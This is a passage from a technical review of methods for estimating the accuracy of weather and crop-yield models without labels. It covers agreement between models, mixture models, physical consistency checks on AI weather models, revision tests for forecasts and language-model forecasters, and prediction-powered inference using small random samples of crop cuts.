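Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an evaluator can estimate a and b from the second equation and use them in the first. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 95% of cases at home and 88% in the new region, and another pair agrees on 80% and 68%. After conversion, the line through these two points has a = 0.88 and b = −0.27. A model with 90% accuracy at home should have about 80% accuracy in the new region.

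A refined version, which also uses each model's own agreement with the others, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight benchmarks where the line held, including 1.3 on satellite images of land use. On two others, of tissue samples and wildlife photographs, the agreement values were widely scattered around the line and the errors were about 5 points. An evaluator can see this scatter without labels, so it is a useful warning of larger errors.

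Agreement between models followed the same line as accuracy only for neural networks. The two lines differed for random forests and other older methods, so agreement can't be used to estimate the accuracy of many crop models, including the tree methods favoured in the Sierra Leone rice study.

Models can also agree because they share an error, as the five copies of FourCastNet trained on data without strong cyclones did when forecasting Hurricane Lee. An evaluator would then mistake their agreement for accuracy.

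### Mixture models over several classifiers

A mixture model treats the unknown outcome as a hidden category and infers it from the scores of several classifiers. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine this approach with a few labels. Write s for the list of probabilities that the classifiers give in one case, and πₖ for how common outcome k is. The model is

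p(s) = Σₖ πₖ p(s | y = k)

The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, works as follows:

1. Guess the outcome of each unlabelled case from the classifiers' average score.
2. Use the guesses and the true labels to estimate how common each outcome is and which scores usually accompany it.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each outcome in every unlabelled case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
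5. Draw outcomes for the unlabelled cases from the final probabilities, score the classifiers against them and the true labels, and average over many draws.

Suppose rain falls on 40% of days and one day's scores are six times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. The probability of rain that day is 0.4 × 6 / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6) = 0.8.

With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the method estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average, across tasks in healthcare, content moderation and chemistry. The closest competing method was off by 3.4 points. Its estimate of calibration error was as accurate as one made from 539 labels alone. For estimating accuracy, the method's advantage over using labels alone shrinks quickly as labels are added. Its error was 5.6 times smaller with 20 labels, but only 1.6 times smaller with 100.

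These tests drew the labelled and unlabelled cases from the same population, so a weather service would need its 20 labels to come from the new district. The method can make a small set of measurements more useful, but it can't replace them.

The mixture model's hidden categories must also match the real outcomes. If every forecasting model detects widespread rain but misses local storms, the scores on stormy days will look like those on dry days. The mixture model will then classify most stormy days as dry and overstate every forecasting model's accuracy. If such storms occur on 5% of days, a sample of 20 labelled days will include only about one. Older methods for combining several judges make the stricter assumption that the judges' errors are independent given the true outcome. Triple collocation makes a similar assumption for continuous data.

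### Why every method needs an assumption

All these methods can fail for the same reason, which a short argument makes clear:

1. A label-free method uses only labelled cases from elsewhere, the inputs in the target region, and the model's predictions.
2. Two possible worlds can match in all of these and still have different outcomes in the target region. In the highland example, the model could be wrong on 30% of the new highland cases in one world and 50% in the other.
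3. Given the same data, the method produces the same estimate in both worlds.
4. The true error rates are 22% and 34%, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one world. Even the safest choice, 28%, is off by 6 points in both.

A method can therefore be right only if something outside the data rules out one of the worlds. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, if nothing restricts which classifier the evaluator might have to assess, its accuracy in the target can be determined only if the data and the assumptions together fix the probability of each outcome for every input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also make the best possible predictions, so estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as the forecasting problem itself. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that predicting continuous outcomes in a new setting also requires an assumption of this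 kind.

Two reasonable assumptions can fit the same data and give different estimates of accuracy. Suppose a model forecasts rain whenever it detects cold cloud. In the labelled region, rain falls on 20% of days, and cold cloud appears on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, so the model is wrong on 12% of days. In the new region, cold cloud appears on 45% of days. An evaluator who assumes that rain is as likely as before on days with cold cloud, and on days without it, will estimate that it rains on 33% of days and that the model is wrong on 18%. An evaluator who assumes instead that cold cloud is as likely as before on rainy days, and on dry days, will estimate that it rains on 50% of days and that the model is wrong on 15%. More satellite images would not show which assumption is right, so the evaluators would need rain gauge readings from the new region.

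The argument rules out a method that works for every possible shift, but it doesn't show that label-free estimates are usually bad. Real shifts may be milder than the worst case, and the errors of one to three points on some benchmarks suggest that they often are. However, researchers can build a benchmark only where somebody has recorded the outcomes. Places without records may differ in ways that affect accuracy, so the estimates could have larger errors there than on the benchmarks.

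Without assumptions about the missing labels, an evaluator can only give a range for a model's accuracy. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) calculate this range by supposing first that the model was right on every unlabelled case, then that it was wrong on all of them. Suppose a model forecasts whether the harvest will fail in each of 100 districts, and officials collect no harvest data from 30 districts where crops did badly. If the model is right in 63 of the other 70, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. Dervovic and Cashmore consider such ranges too wide to be useful, so they fill in the missing labels at random, using calibrated probabilities. This narrows the range but assumes that the probabilities are also right for the 30 districts without data.

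### Faulty inputs

A crop model's greenness readings can fall because the crops are doing worse or because haze has dimmed the images. Importance weighting assumes the crops are doing worse and gives more weight to labelled fields with poor crops. Optimal transport is better suited to haze. It assumes that only the recording of the inputs has changed, so it matches each new input with a labelled case and carries over that case's outcome.

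In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They made inactive users more common, introduced a fault that recorded no activity for half the users, or did both. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

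| What changed | Assuming the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the change it assumes. When both changes occurred, an evaluator would have done better to keep the old score.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in the labelled data, weighting those data using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and rerunning the model. In the crop example, reproducing the fault would mean adding similar haze to the labelled images. The combined method had the lowest error in most of their comparisons. In one test, the model predicted the logarithm of a trip's duration. When a fault changed the scales or category codes of the inputs, importance weighting's estimate of the model's average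 error was off by 0.13 on the log scale, and the combined method's estimate was off by 0.014.

However, the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so they knew which ones to reproduce. In a twelve-week demonstration, the combined method missed a sharp fall in performance that the simulated faults had not caused. The fall came as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

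Sometimes a service only needs to know whether a model has become less accurate. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on labelled data to estimate, from 12 measures of confidence, the chance that each prediction is correct. A statistical test then compares the average estimate for the new data with the average for the original test data. The filter approves the model only if there is good evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin.

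In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images of land use, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. That is encouraging for crop mapping, but the experiments reused 46 sets of target images and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would. Pouget and colleagues also show that the filter cannot guarantee a limit on false approvals unless the estimated chances are well calibrated in the target. They recommend checking the calibration periodically with a small labelled sample.

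A model's confidence can be a misleading sign of accuracy when the model predicts the same few categories for everything. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures and found that the best ones give a model a higher score both for confidence and for spreading its predictions across categories. Such measures may be less reliable when one category is much more common than the others. For example, a model that forecasts no rain every day of the dry season would look faulty, though it may be nearly always right.

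*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's accuracy using CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions. The method rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the tested model's confidence, averages the two sets of predictions, and measures how closely the tested model matches that average. The average error over 18 sets of tests was 6.5 points, compared with about 8.5 for thresholded confidence and 6.7 for the best rival. On satellite images, thresholded confidence did better, with an error of 2.3 points against 3.4. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random numbers, the average error rose only to 8.1. They see this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that an evaluator might not notice if CLIP's predictions were worthless.

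*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict other models' accuracy. This predictor learns from many reference models how accuracy changes as the data differ more from each model's training data. It then adapts to each new model using labelled synthetic data. Its average error was 3.7 points for models that write database queries and 3.8 for image classifiers, compared with about 17.5 for thresholded confidence. Averaging a new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets gave errors of about 10 points.

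A weather service could train a similar evaluator on regions with many stations, but the evaluator would learn only how accuracy changes between well-observed places. To find out whether this helps elsewhere, the service would have to leave whole regions out of the training data and test the evaluator on them.

Across these studies, the error of thresholded confidence ranges from about 2 points on some datasets to more than 17 on others. An evaluator therefore can't use a published error figure as the margin of error for a new district.

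### From categories to quantities

Importance weighting applies directly to forecasts of quantities, because S can be the squared error of a forecast in millimetres or tonnes per hectare. The estimate can be noisier, though, because a single large miss with a large weight can dominate the average. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) offers an alternative that uses simulated outcomes, for linear regression and other models. Both approaches assume that outcomes depend on the inputs in the same way in the two places, so reweighting fields by how they look would probably not have revealed how large the maize models' errors were in Rwanda.

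Thresholded confidence is harder to adapt to rainfall forecasts because they are almost never exactly right, so the threshold can't be set to match the share of correct predictions. An evaluator could estimate the error from an ensemble's spread, but only if spread and error are related in the same way in the new region.

Agreement between forecasts of quantities also needs a different calculation. If two forecasts have errors e₁ and e₂, then

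average of (f₁ − f₂)² = average of e₁² + average of e₂² − 2 × average of e₁e₂

Suppose both forecasts have a mean squared error of 4 and no overall bias. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average squared difference between the forecasts is 8, and halving it gives the correct error of 4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average squared difference is only 4, and halving it gives 2, which is half the true error. The comparison of ten AI weather models suggests that a correlation of about 0.5 is realistic.

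An evaluator can turn forecast amounts into categories, such as whether more than 50 mm of rain will fall in a day. The classifier methods then apply, but accuracy is a poor measure of forecasts for rare events. If such rain falls on 2% of days, a model that never forecasts it is right 98% of the time. A label-free method could estimate that accuracy correctly, and the forecasting service would still not know that the model misses every day of heavy rain.

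## Consistency checks that need no outcomes

Consistency checks don't need any recorded outcomes, unlike label-free accuracy estimates, which still rely on outcomes recorded somewhere else. An evaluator compares a forecast with the laws of physics, or with other forecasts from the same model, and looks for contradictions. If a service gives a 30% chance of more than 20 mm of rain on Thursday and a 40% chance of more than 50 mm, at least one figure is wrong, however much rain falls.

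### Energy at each scale

A wind map contains patterns of many sizes, from jet streams thousands of kilometres long to single storm systems. An energy spectrum separates these patterns by wavelength and gives the wind energy at each one. Too little energy at short wavelengths means the model has blurred the weather, and too much suggests noise.

Gupta and colleagues computed spectra for the seven AI models they tested on the Indian monsoon. GenCast nearly matched ERA5 at every scale. Most of the others showed too little variation at fine scales, which for surface temperature meant patterns shorter than about 300 to 400 km. After nine or ten days, FourCastNet's forecasts reached impossibly large values, first over the poles and then across the globe, so they could be rejected without any observations.

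Blurring is harder to judge because a forecast that averages the possible outcomes may have a smaller squared error than a sharp one. A weak spectrum is therefore a warning mainly for people who need to know about extremes.

In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) measure blurring by effective resolution, the wavelength at which a forecast's wind energy drops below half of ERA5's. They apply this and other physical checks to daily forecasts from 2020.

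### Balance between wind and pressure

Air starts to move from high pressure towards low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it. Well away from the equator and the ground, the two effects nearly balance, and the wind blows along lines of equal pressure. An evaluator can therefore calculate the expected wind from a model's own pressure field:

wind speed = (slope of the pressure surface × gravity) / f

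Here f measures the effect of rotation and is proportional to the sine of the latitude. If a pressure surface drops by 30 m over 300 km, the balanced wind is about 10 m/s at 45° latitude.

Real winds depart from this balance, especially in storms, so a good model should not match it exactly. Kasteleyn and colleagues calculate the typical gap between the forecast wind and the balanced wind, then subtract the corresponding gap in ERA5. The difference should be close to zero.

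| Model | Effective resolution at 12 hours | Effective resolution at 10 days | Excess wind imbalance at 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | 112 km | 112 km | 0.2 m/s |
| NeuralGCM | 315 km | 315 km | −0.5 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 505 km | 1.8 m/s |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 1,127 km | 2.1 m/s |
| FuXi | 334 km | 3,128 km | 28.8 m/s |

NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a physics solver, retained its energy at scales down to the limit of its coarse grid. FuXi's wind and pressure were out of balance by day ten. Some of that imbalance may come from noise in its pressure field, because the calculation depends on small differences between neighbouring cells.

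This check is of little use in much of Africa. At 10° latitude the same pressure slope implies a wind of about 39 m/s, and at the equator the formula divides by zero. Kasteleyn and colleagues leave out everything within 10° of the equator, including all of Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda.

Some physical laws apply everywhere. For example, the total mass of dry air should hardly change in ten days, yet GraphCast lost about 0.003% of it a day. That is certainly an error, but it lowers the average surface pressure by only about 0.03 hPa a day, too little to matter to a farmer. NeuralGCM's loss was close to zero, but this is weak evidence about the model because the calculation used surface pressure from ERA5, which determines nearly all of the total.

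### How a disturbance spreads

Small disturbances should grow in a chaotic atmosphere. An evaluator can run a model twice from almost identical starting states and check whether the two forecasts diverge. If the difference shrinks instead, an ensemble made by varying the starting state will be too narrow.

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classical experiments of this general kind on Pangu-Weather. They started from steady, time-averaged conditions, added a local disturbance, and tracked how quickly it spread and how its shape changed. These conditions were unlike anything in the training data, so the model could not reproduce a past case.

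In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam added a constant source of heat in the tropics. Pangu-Weather produced the wind pattern that theory predicts near the heating, along with large waves that travelled towards higher latitudes. They conclude from all four experiments that the model had learned realistic physics. The heating experiment is especially useful because it tests the model in the tropics, where the wind-pressure check fails. But a model can respond correctly to an idealised heat source and still forecast a storm in the wrong district.

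*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes another test for FourCastNet, Aurora, GraphCast and Prithvi WxC. During a forecast, the evaluator replaces some variables with their values from a reanalysis and checks whether the others improve. If correcting the temperatures does not improve the winds, the model has probably not learned how the two are related. The test needs a reanalysis value for each date, and it is less informative where the reanalysis is poor.

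### The test on revisions

Forecasters usually update the probability of an event several times before it happens. If they use all the available information, they should not be able to predict whether the next update will raise or lower it. If a 30% chance of rain on Thursday usually rises to 40% the next day, the forecast should have been 40% already. Mathematicians call a sequence without such predictable drift a martingale.

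Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this property. Write p for the current probability and p′ for the next one. Movement is the squared revision, (p′ − p)², and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the outcome is certain. For any single revision,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

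If revisions are unpredictable, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any period. An event first given a 30% chance has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its total squared movement should average 0.21 by the time the outcome is certain.

Suppose the 30% forecast is equally likely to change to 0% or 60% the next day, and the event happens 60% of the time when the forecast is 60%.

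| Successive probabilities | Chance of this sequence | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 0% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 30%, 60%, 100% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 30%, 60%, 0% | 20% | 0.45 |

The weighted average is 0.21. More movement than this suggests that the forecaster overreacts to new information, and less suggests underreaction. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the outcome, because the rule also holds between the first forecast and any later one. The weather service updates India's monsoon forecasts every Wednesday, so they would suit this test.

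Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Probabilities from an algorithm that predicts baseball games moved slightly too little. For prices on a large betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

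Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 15 events that start at 30%. Random noise can look like overreaction. If the chance of rain stays at 30% while a service runs a new 64-member ensemble for each of ten updates, sampling alone adds about 0.07 to the total movement, a third of the expected 0.21. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, includes a correction for noisy probabilities.

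The test also misses some predictable revisions. When p is 50%, the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever the next forecast is, so a model that always raises a 50% forecast to 75% passes. An evaluator should also check that the average revision is zero.

For forecasts of quantities, the expected squared change in the forecast average should similarly equal the expected fall in the forecast's variance. If an ensemble's variance for Thursday's temperature falls from 9 to 5 overnight, its average should typically move by about 2°C. Much smaller movements would suggest that the ensemble's variance is shrinking faster than the new information justifies.

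This rule tests only changes in the variance, though. An ensemble whose variance is too small by 3 every day would pass, because the same error cancels out of each difference. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove more generally that a sequence of forecasts is calibrated only if it is a martingale and the last forecast matches the distribution of outcomes, and checking the second condition requires observations.

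They also propose a more complete test of the first condition. The evaluator draws a random value from each new forecast and finds its rank within the previous forecast's distribution. If the sequence is a martingale, every rank is equally likely and the ranks are independent. The test would detect a forecaster who moves only halfway towards each new estimate to avoid a sudden change, because the next revision would tend to go in the same direction.

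### Language models that forecast events

Language models can forecast elections, prices and other events by reasoning about them in text. Some outcomes will not be known for years, so researchers have checked the forecasts for contradictions instead.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a general method of finding questions whose true answers must be related, even if nobody knows them, and checking whether the model's answers are related in the same way. For example, a model's predictions of the men's 100-metre world record time should not rise from one year to the next.

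The first test was on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain positions cannot change who is winning, yet in one case it changed the program's estimated winning chances by 69%. Such large errors were rare, and a targeted search found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Passing a random set of checks is therefore weak evidence that a model has no serious faults.

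GPT-4, then a leading language model, gave highly inconsistent answers to 11% of question pairs that asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite. It did so on 59% of harder checks, which tested whether its conditional probabilities followed Bayes' rule. Prompting it to consider the opposite question reduced the rate for opposite pairs to 3%, but the rate for the Bayes' rule checks rose to 69%.

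Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measure each contradiction by arbitrage, the profit a bettor could make whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. A bettor could sell one bet on each outcome, priced at $0.50 and $0.60, with the winning bet paying $1. The bettor would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, making $0.10 whether or not it rains.

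Their measure uses a market whose prices change as people bet, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. If a is the stated probability of an event and b the stated probability of its opposite, the profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a + b = 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. For 11% and 99%, which also add up to 110%, it is about 0.06, because errors near certainty count for more.

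They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose answers were already known. The models that contradicted themselves more also tended to forecast worse. Across the models, the correlation between average arbitrage profit and the Brier score was 0.62 on one set of questions and 0.49 on another. A second measure, based on a statistical test, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

Part of this relationship arises because better models are better at both tasks. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38, so average arbitrage was only slightly more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The best single check compared the chance of two events both happening with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Its correlations were 0.92 and 0.71, but they are high partly by luck because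 it was the best of ten checks. The check on opposite events had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so it did not reliably indicate accuracy.

Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's probabilities to remove the arbitrage on certain checks, the model improved on those checks, but not reliably on the others or on real outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model for accuracy on the outcomes of past events reduced its arbitrage violations by 15%, although it became less consistent about opposite events.

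In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied the revision test to language models' reasoning by measuring whether a model's initial probability predicted how that probability changed as it reasoned. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, higher initial probabilities tended to rise more, so the models were reinforcing their initial estimates. On forecasting questions, stronger reinforcement was associated with worse Brier scores. A second language model estimated the probabilities from the text, but random errors in its estimates of the initial probability would bias the result toward higher initial probabilities falling.

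Simple consistency checks may already be too easy to distinguish the best models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested did very well on two such checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply one another.

### Forecasts that are consistent and wrong

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but a consistent forecast can still be useless. For example, climatology that gives a 40% chance of rain every 10 October is always consistent. It passes the revision test because its probability does not change as the date approaches, so movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks.

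Weather ensembles pass many logical checks automatically. Every ensemble member with more than 50 mm of rain on Thursday also has more than 20 mm, so probabilities counted from the members cannot be higher for 50 mm than for 20 mm. That contradiction could arise if a service recalibrated the two probabilities separately. Logical checks are more useful for finding faults in later processing, or in a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, than for judging the weather model.

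Adding more logical checks cannot show that a model's forecasts are accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to test a whole set of probabilities at once. The theorem says that no one can guarantee a profit by betting at those probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. A model that passes this test will pass any other coherence test on the same answers, but Andrews warns that its beliefs "could be terrible".

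A weather model can also be consistent with the reanalysis but wrong about conditions on the ground. Luitel and colleagues found that GraphCast closely reproduced ERA5's vertical pattern of heating in the monsoon atmosphere. But the variance of its rainfall over time was only about 63% of that in the satellite estimates. Over the Western Ghats, the mountains along India's west coast, it underestimated peak rainfall by 15 to 20% one day ahead and 25 to 30% three days ahead.

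The revision test has the same weakness. Suppose rain falls on 40% of days in a district but ERA5 shows it on only 20%. A model that forecasts ERA5's rain well will revise its probabilities correctly and pass, while giving farmers half the true chance of rain on average. Consistency checks are therefore better for rejecting faulty models than for choosing among those that pass. They take little effort, so an evaluator can run them first and save the few available rain gauges for testing the remaining models.

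## Using a few new measurements and field trials

An evaluator needs measurements to test the models that pass the consistency checks, but may be able to afford only 50 crop cuts in a district with thousands of fields. Fifty can be enough to correct a model's estimate of the harvest if the evaluator chooses the fields at random. Finding out whether a forecast helps farmers requires a separate study in which some farmers receive it and others do not.

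### Correcting predictions with 50 crop cuts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few measurements. The evaluator averages the model's predictions over N unmeasured fields, then adds the average error on n measured ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here f is a predicted yield and y a measured one. If the predictions average 2.3 t/ha, and the crop cuts are on average 0.4 t/ha below the predictions for the same fields, the estimate is 1.9 t/ha. When both sets of fields are random samples, its variance is

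Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Suppose yields have a standard deviation of 1 t/ha. The average of 50 crop cuts then has a standard error of 1/√50 = 0.14 t/ha. Suppose there are also predictions for 5,000 fields, with a standard deviation of 0.8 t/ha for the predictions and 0.6 t/ha for their errors. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.64/5,000 + 0.36/50 = 0.0073, so the standard error falls to 0.086 t/ha, the same as 136 crop cuts alone would give. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 measured errors, so predicting yields for 50,000 fields would raise the equivalent only to 139 crop cuts.

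The method can also estimate a model's mean squared error. The evaluator guesses the squared error in every field, for example from the variance of an ensemble, and then corrects the average guess using the squared errors on the measured fields. Unlike a label-free estimate, this one stays unbiased in an unfamiliar region even if the guesses are poor.

Poor predictions can still make an estimate less precise. If the predictions in the example were random numbers with the same spread, the standard error would be 0.18, worse than ignoring them. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the predictions by a factor λ:

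estimate = (average of y) − λ × (average of f on measured fields − average of f on unmeasured fields)

λ = N/(n + N) × Cov(y, f)/Var(f)

In the example, λ is 0.99. If the predictions were random numbers, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be just the average of the crop cuts. In large samples, this version is never less precise than the crop cuts alone.

Medical researchers have long used surrogate outcomes in a similar way, such as an enzyme level in the blood that indicates damage to the heart muscle. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, compare predictions to these surrogates. They improve precision by first recalibrating the predictions, using the measured cases to learn how the true outcome depends on the prediction and on other information.

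### When surveyors cut only roadside fields

The measured fields have to be a random sample of the area the estimate describes. Surveyors with little time tend to choose fields near a road, which may have better access to fertiliser. Suppose a district looks like this:

| Fields | Share of district | Average prediction (t/ha) | True average (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a road | 20% | 2.60 | 2.50 |
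| Far from a road | 80% | 1.85 | 1.25 |
| All | 100% | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Crop cuts from roadside fields alone would give an average yield of 2.5 t/ha, which is 1 t/ha too high. Prediction-powered inference gets closer because the model correctly predicts lower yields in remote fields. But the model is only 0.1 t/ha too high near roads, so the evaluator corrects its average from 2.0 to 1.9 t/ha, which is still 0.4 t/ha too high. With 50 crop cuts, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.17 t/ha, so the interval would exclude the true yield. Using 500 roadside cuts would shrink the margin to about 0.06 t/ha but would not reduce the bias.

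Importance weighting could not reliably fix this, since it assumes that outcomes depend on the inputs in the same way in both groups of fields. Random selection makes that assumption unnecessary because factors the model doesn't capture, such as seed variety, are on average as common in the sample as in the district.

A team may be unable to measure every field it selected at random. Some farmers harvest before the team arrives, and floods may cut off a village. If the team replaces those fields with convenient ones, the sample is no longer random, so the evaluator should report how many of the originally selected fields went unmeasured.

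Teams also save on travel by taking crop cuts from several fields in each village, but this provides less information than sampling the same number of independent fields. If errors within a village have a correlation of 0.3, ten fields in each of five villages provide about as much information as 14 independent fields.

### Nearly 20,000 fields with crop cuts and photographs

*Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (Li, Irgau and colleagues, 2025) applied PPI++ to 19,485 rice and maize fields in Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The data came from Pula, a company whose crop insurance is based on the average yield of a zone. At harvest, surveyors photographed each field and made two random crop cuts in it. A neural network learned to predict the yield from the photograph, and a regression then adjusted its predictions using the field's coordinates. The team used five-fold cross-validation,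 so no network predicted yields for fields it had trained on.

The table shows how much the photographs increased the effective number of crop cuts. R² is the share of yield variation within a zone that the network explained. The last column, calculated from the gains, shows how many extra photographs added as much information as one extra crop cut.

| Crop and harvest | Fields | R² within zones | Gain in effective sample | Photographs per crop cut |
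|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, Nigeria 2022 | 826 | 0.20 | 73% | 5 |
| Maize, Zambia 2023 | 3,759 | 0.15 | 12% | 33 |
| Maize, Zambia 2024 | 10,727 | 0.14 | 12% | 33 |
| Maize, Zimbabwe 2024 | 4,173 | 0.26 | 23% | 17 |

In Zambia, the photographs would save money only if a crop cut cost more than 33 times as much as a photograph. Somebody still has to travel to each field to take a photograph, whereas satellite predictions cost almost nothing per extra field, so even a small gain from them could be worthwhile.

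The gain for Nigerian rice is uncertain. In theory, the effective sample should grow by a factor of about

1 / (1 − R² × N/(N + n))

Four photographs for every crop cut and an R² of 0.20 give a gain of about 19%, far below 73%. The rice data cover only 29 zones, and Li and colleagues report that their own theoretical values lie within the margins of error for all four datasets. The true gain for rice may therefore be much smaller than 73%.

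The network was much better at distinguishing between zones than between fields within a zone. Its R² across all the Nigerian zones was 0.67, but the insurer already has crop cuts in every zone, so only the variation within zones matters for the gain.

All these gains come from a simulation, because every field in the dataset had crop cuts. The team repeatedly drew fields at random to stand in for measured and unmeasured ones, so the two groups were alike. An insurer would have to choose the fields to cut at random to achieve this. The 95% intervals contained the simulated true average 95% of the time for rice and 92 to 93% of the time for maize. Maize yields are very uneven, and maize intervals from crop cuts alone fell short of 95% by nearly as much.

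### Choosing where to measure

A simple random sample is the easiest way to get an unbiased estimate of a model's average error, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose a detector flags 500 of a district's 5,000 fields as unlike the training data. A random sample of 50 would include about five of them. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 t/ha, the estimated average error on the flagged fields would have a standard error of 0.27 t/ha, so the sample would reveal only a severe problem.

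The evaluator could instead randomly choose 25 of the flagged fields and 25 of the others. This reduces the standard error for the flagged fields to 0.12. However, flagged fields now make up half the sample but only a tenth of the district. If the model's predictions are 1 t/ha too high on flagged fields and 0.2 t/ha too high on the rest, the unweighted average error in the sample is 0.6 t/ha, while the average for the district is 0.28 t/ha.

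Weights correct this. Each measured error counts in inverse proportion to the field's chance of selection, π:

average error = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ

N is now the total number of fields. A flagged field had a 1 in 20 chance of being measured, so it represents 20 fields, while any other field had a 1 in 180 chance and represents 180. The weighted errors average 0.28 t/ha, which is correct. The evaluator set the chances and so knows these weights exactly, whereas importance weights usually have to be estimated.

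Targeting makes the district average slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.11 instead of 0.09. But if errors vary more among the flagged fields, some targeting can improve the district average too. The best split gives each group crop cuts in proportion to its number of fields multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. If that standard deviation is 1.8 among the flagged fields and 0.6 elsewhere, 12 or 13 of the 50 crop cuts should go to flagged fields.

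Weighting the results can't correct for fields that had no chance of being selected. An adviser who visits only the fields where the forecast looks most suspicious may find serious errors and should report them. But those visits can't show how common such errors are.

### New weather stations as test sites

A weather station takes readings every day but in only one place, so a long record can't replace more locations. Suppose a model's average rainfall error varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 1 mm a day. Five randomly placed stations would estimate the regional average error with a standard error of at least 0.45 mm, however many years they ran. Twenty stations could reduce it to 0.22 mm.

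The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO) could choose a tenth of its stations at random and withhold their readings from model developers for two seasons. Local forecasters could still use the readings for warnings, as long as the readings stayed out of the training data and the analyses that start the forecasts being tested. After the test, TAHMO could release the readings for training and withhold those from another group of stations.

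Choosing existing stations by lottery gives a fair sample of station sites but not of farmland. For new stations, a weather service could pick random locations within each climate zone and build at the nearest place where someone can protect and maintain the equipment. Moving some inexpensive gauges to new random locations each season would cover more places, but those gauges would not produce the long records needed for climatology.

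### The monsoon trial in Telangana

Even an accurate forecast is of little use to a farmer who cannot act on it. To measure the benefit, researchers can choose by lottery which farmers receive the forecast. The farmers who receive it and those who don't are then alike on average in wealth, soil and weather, so any later differences between the two groups that are larger than chance would produce are due to the forecast.

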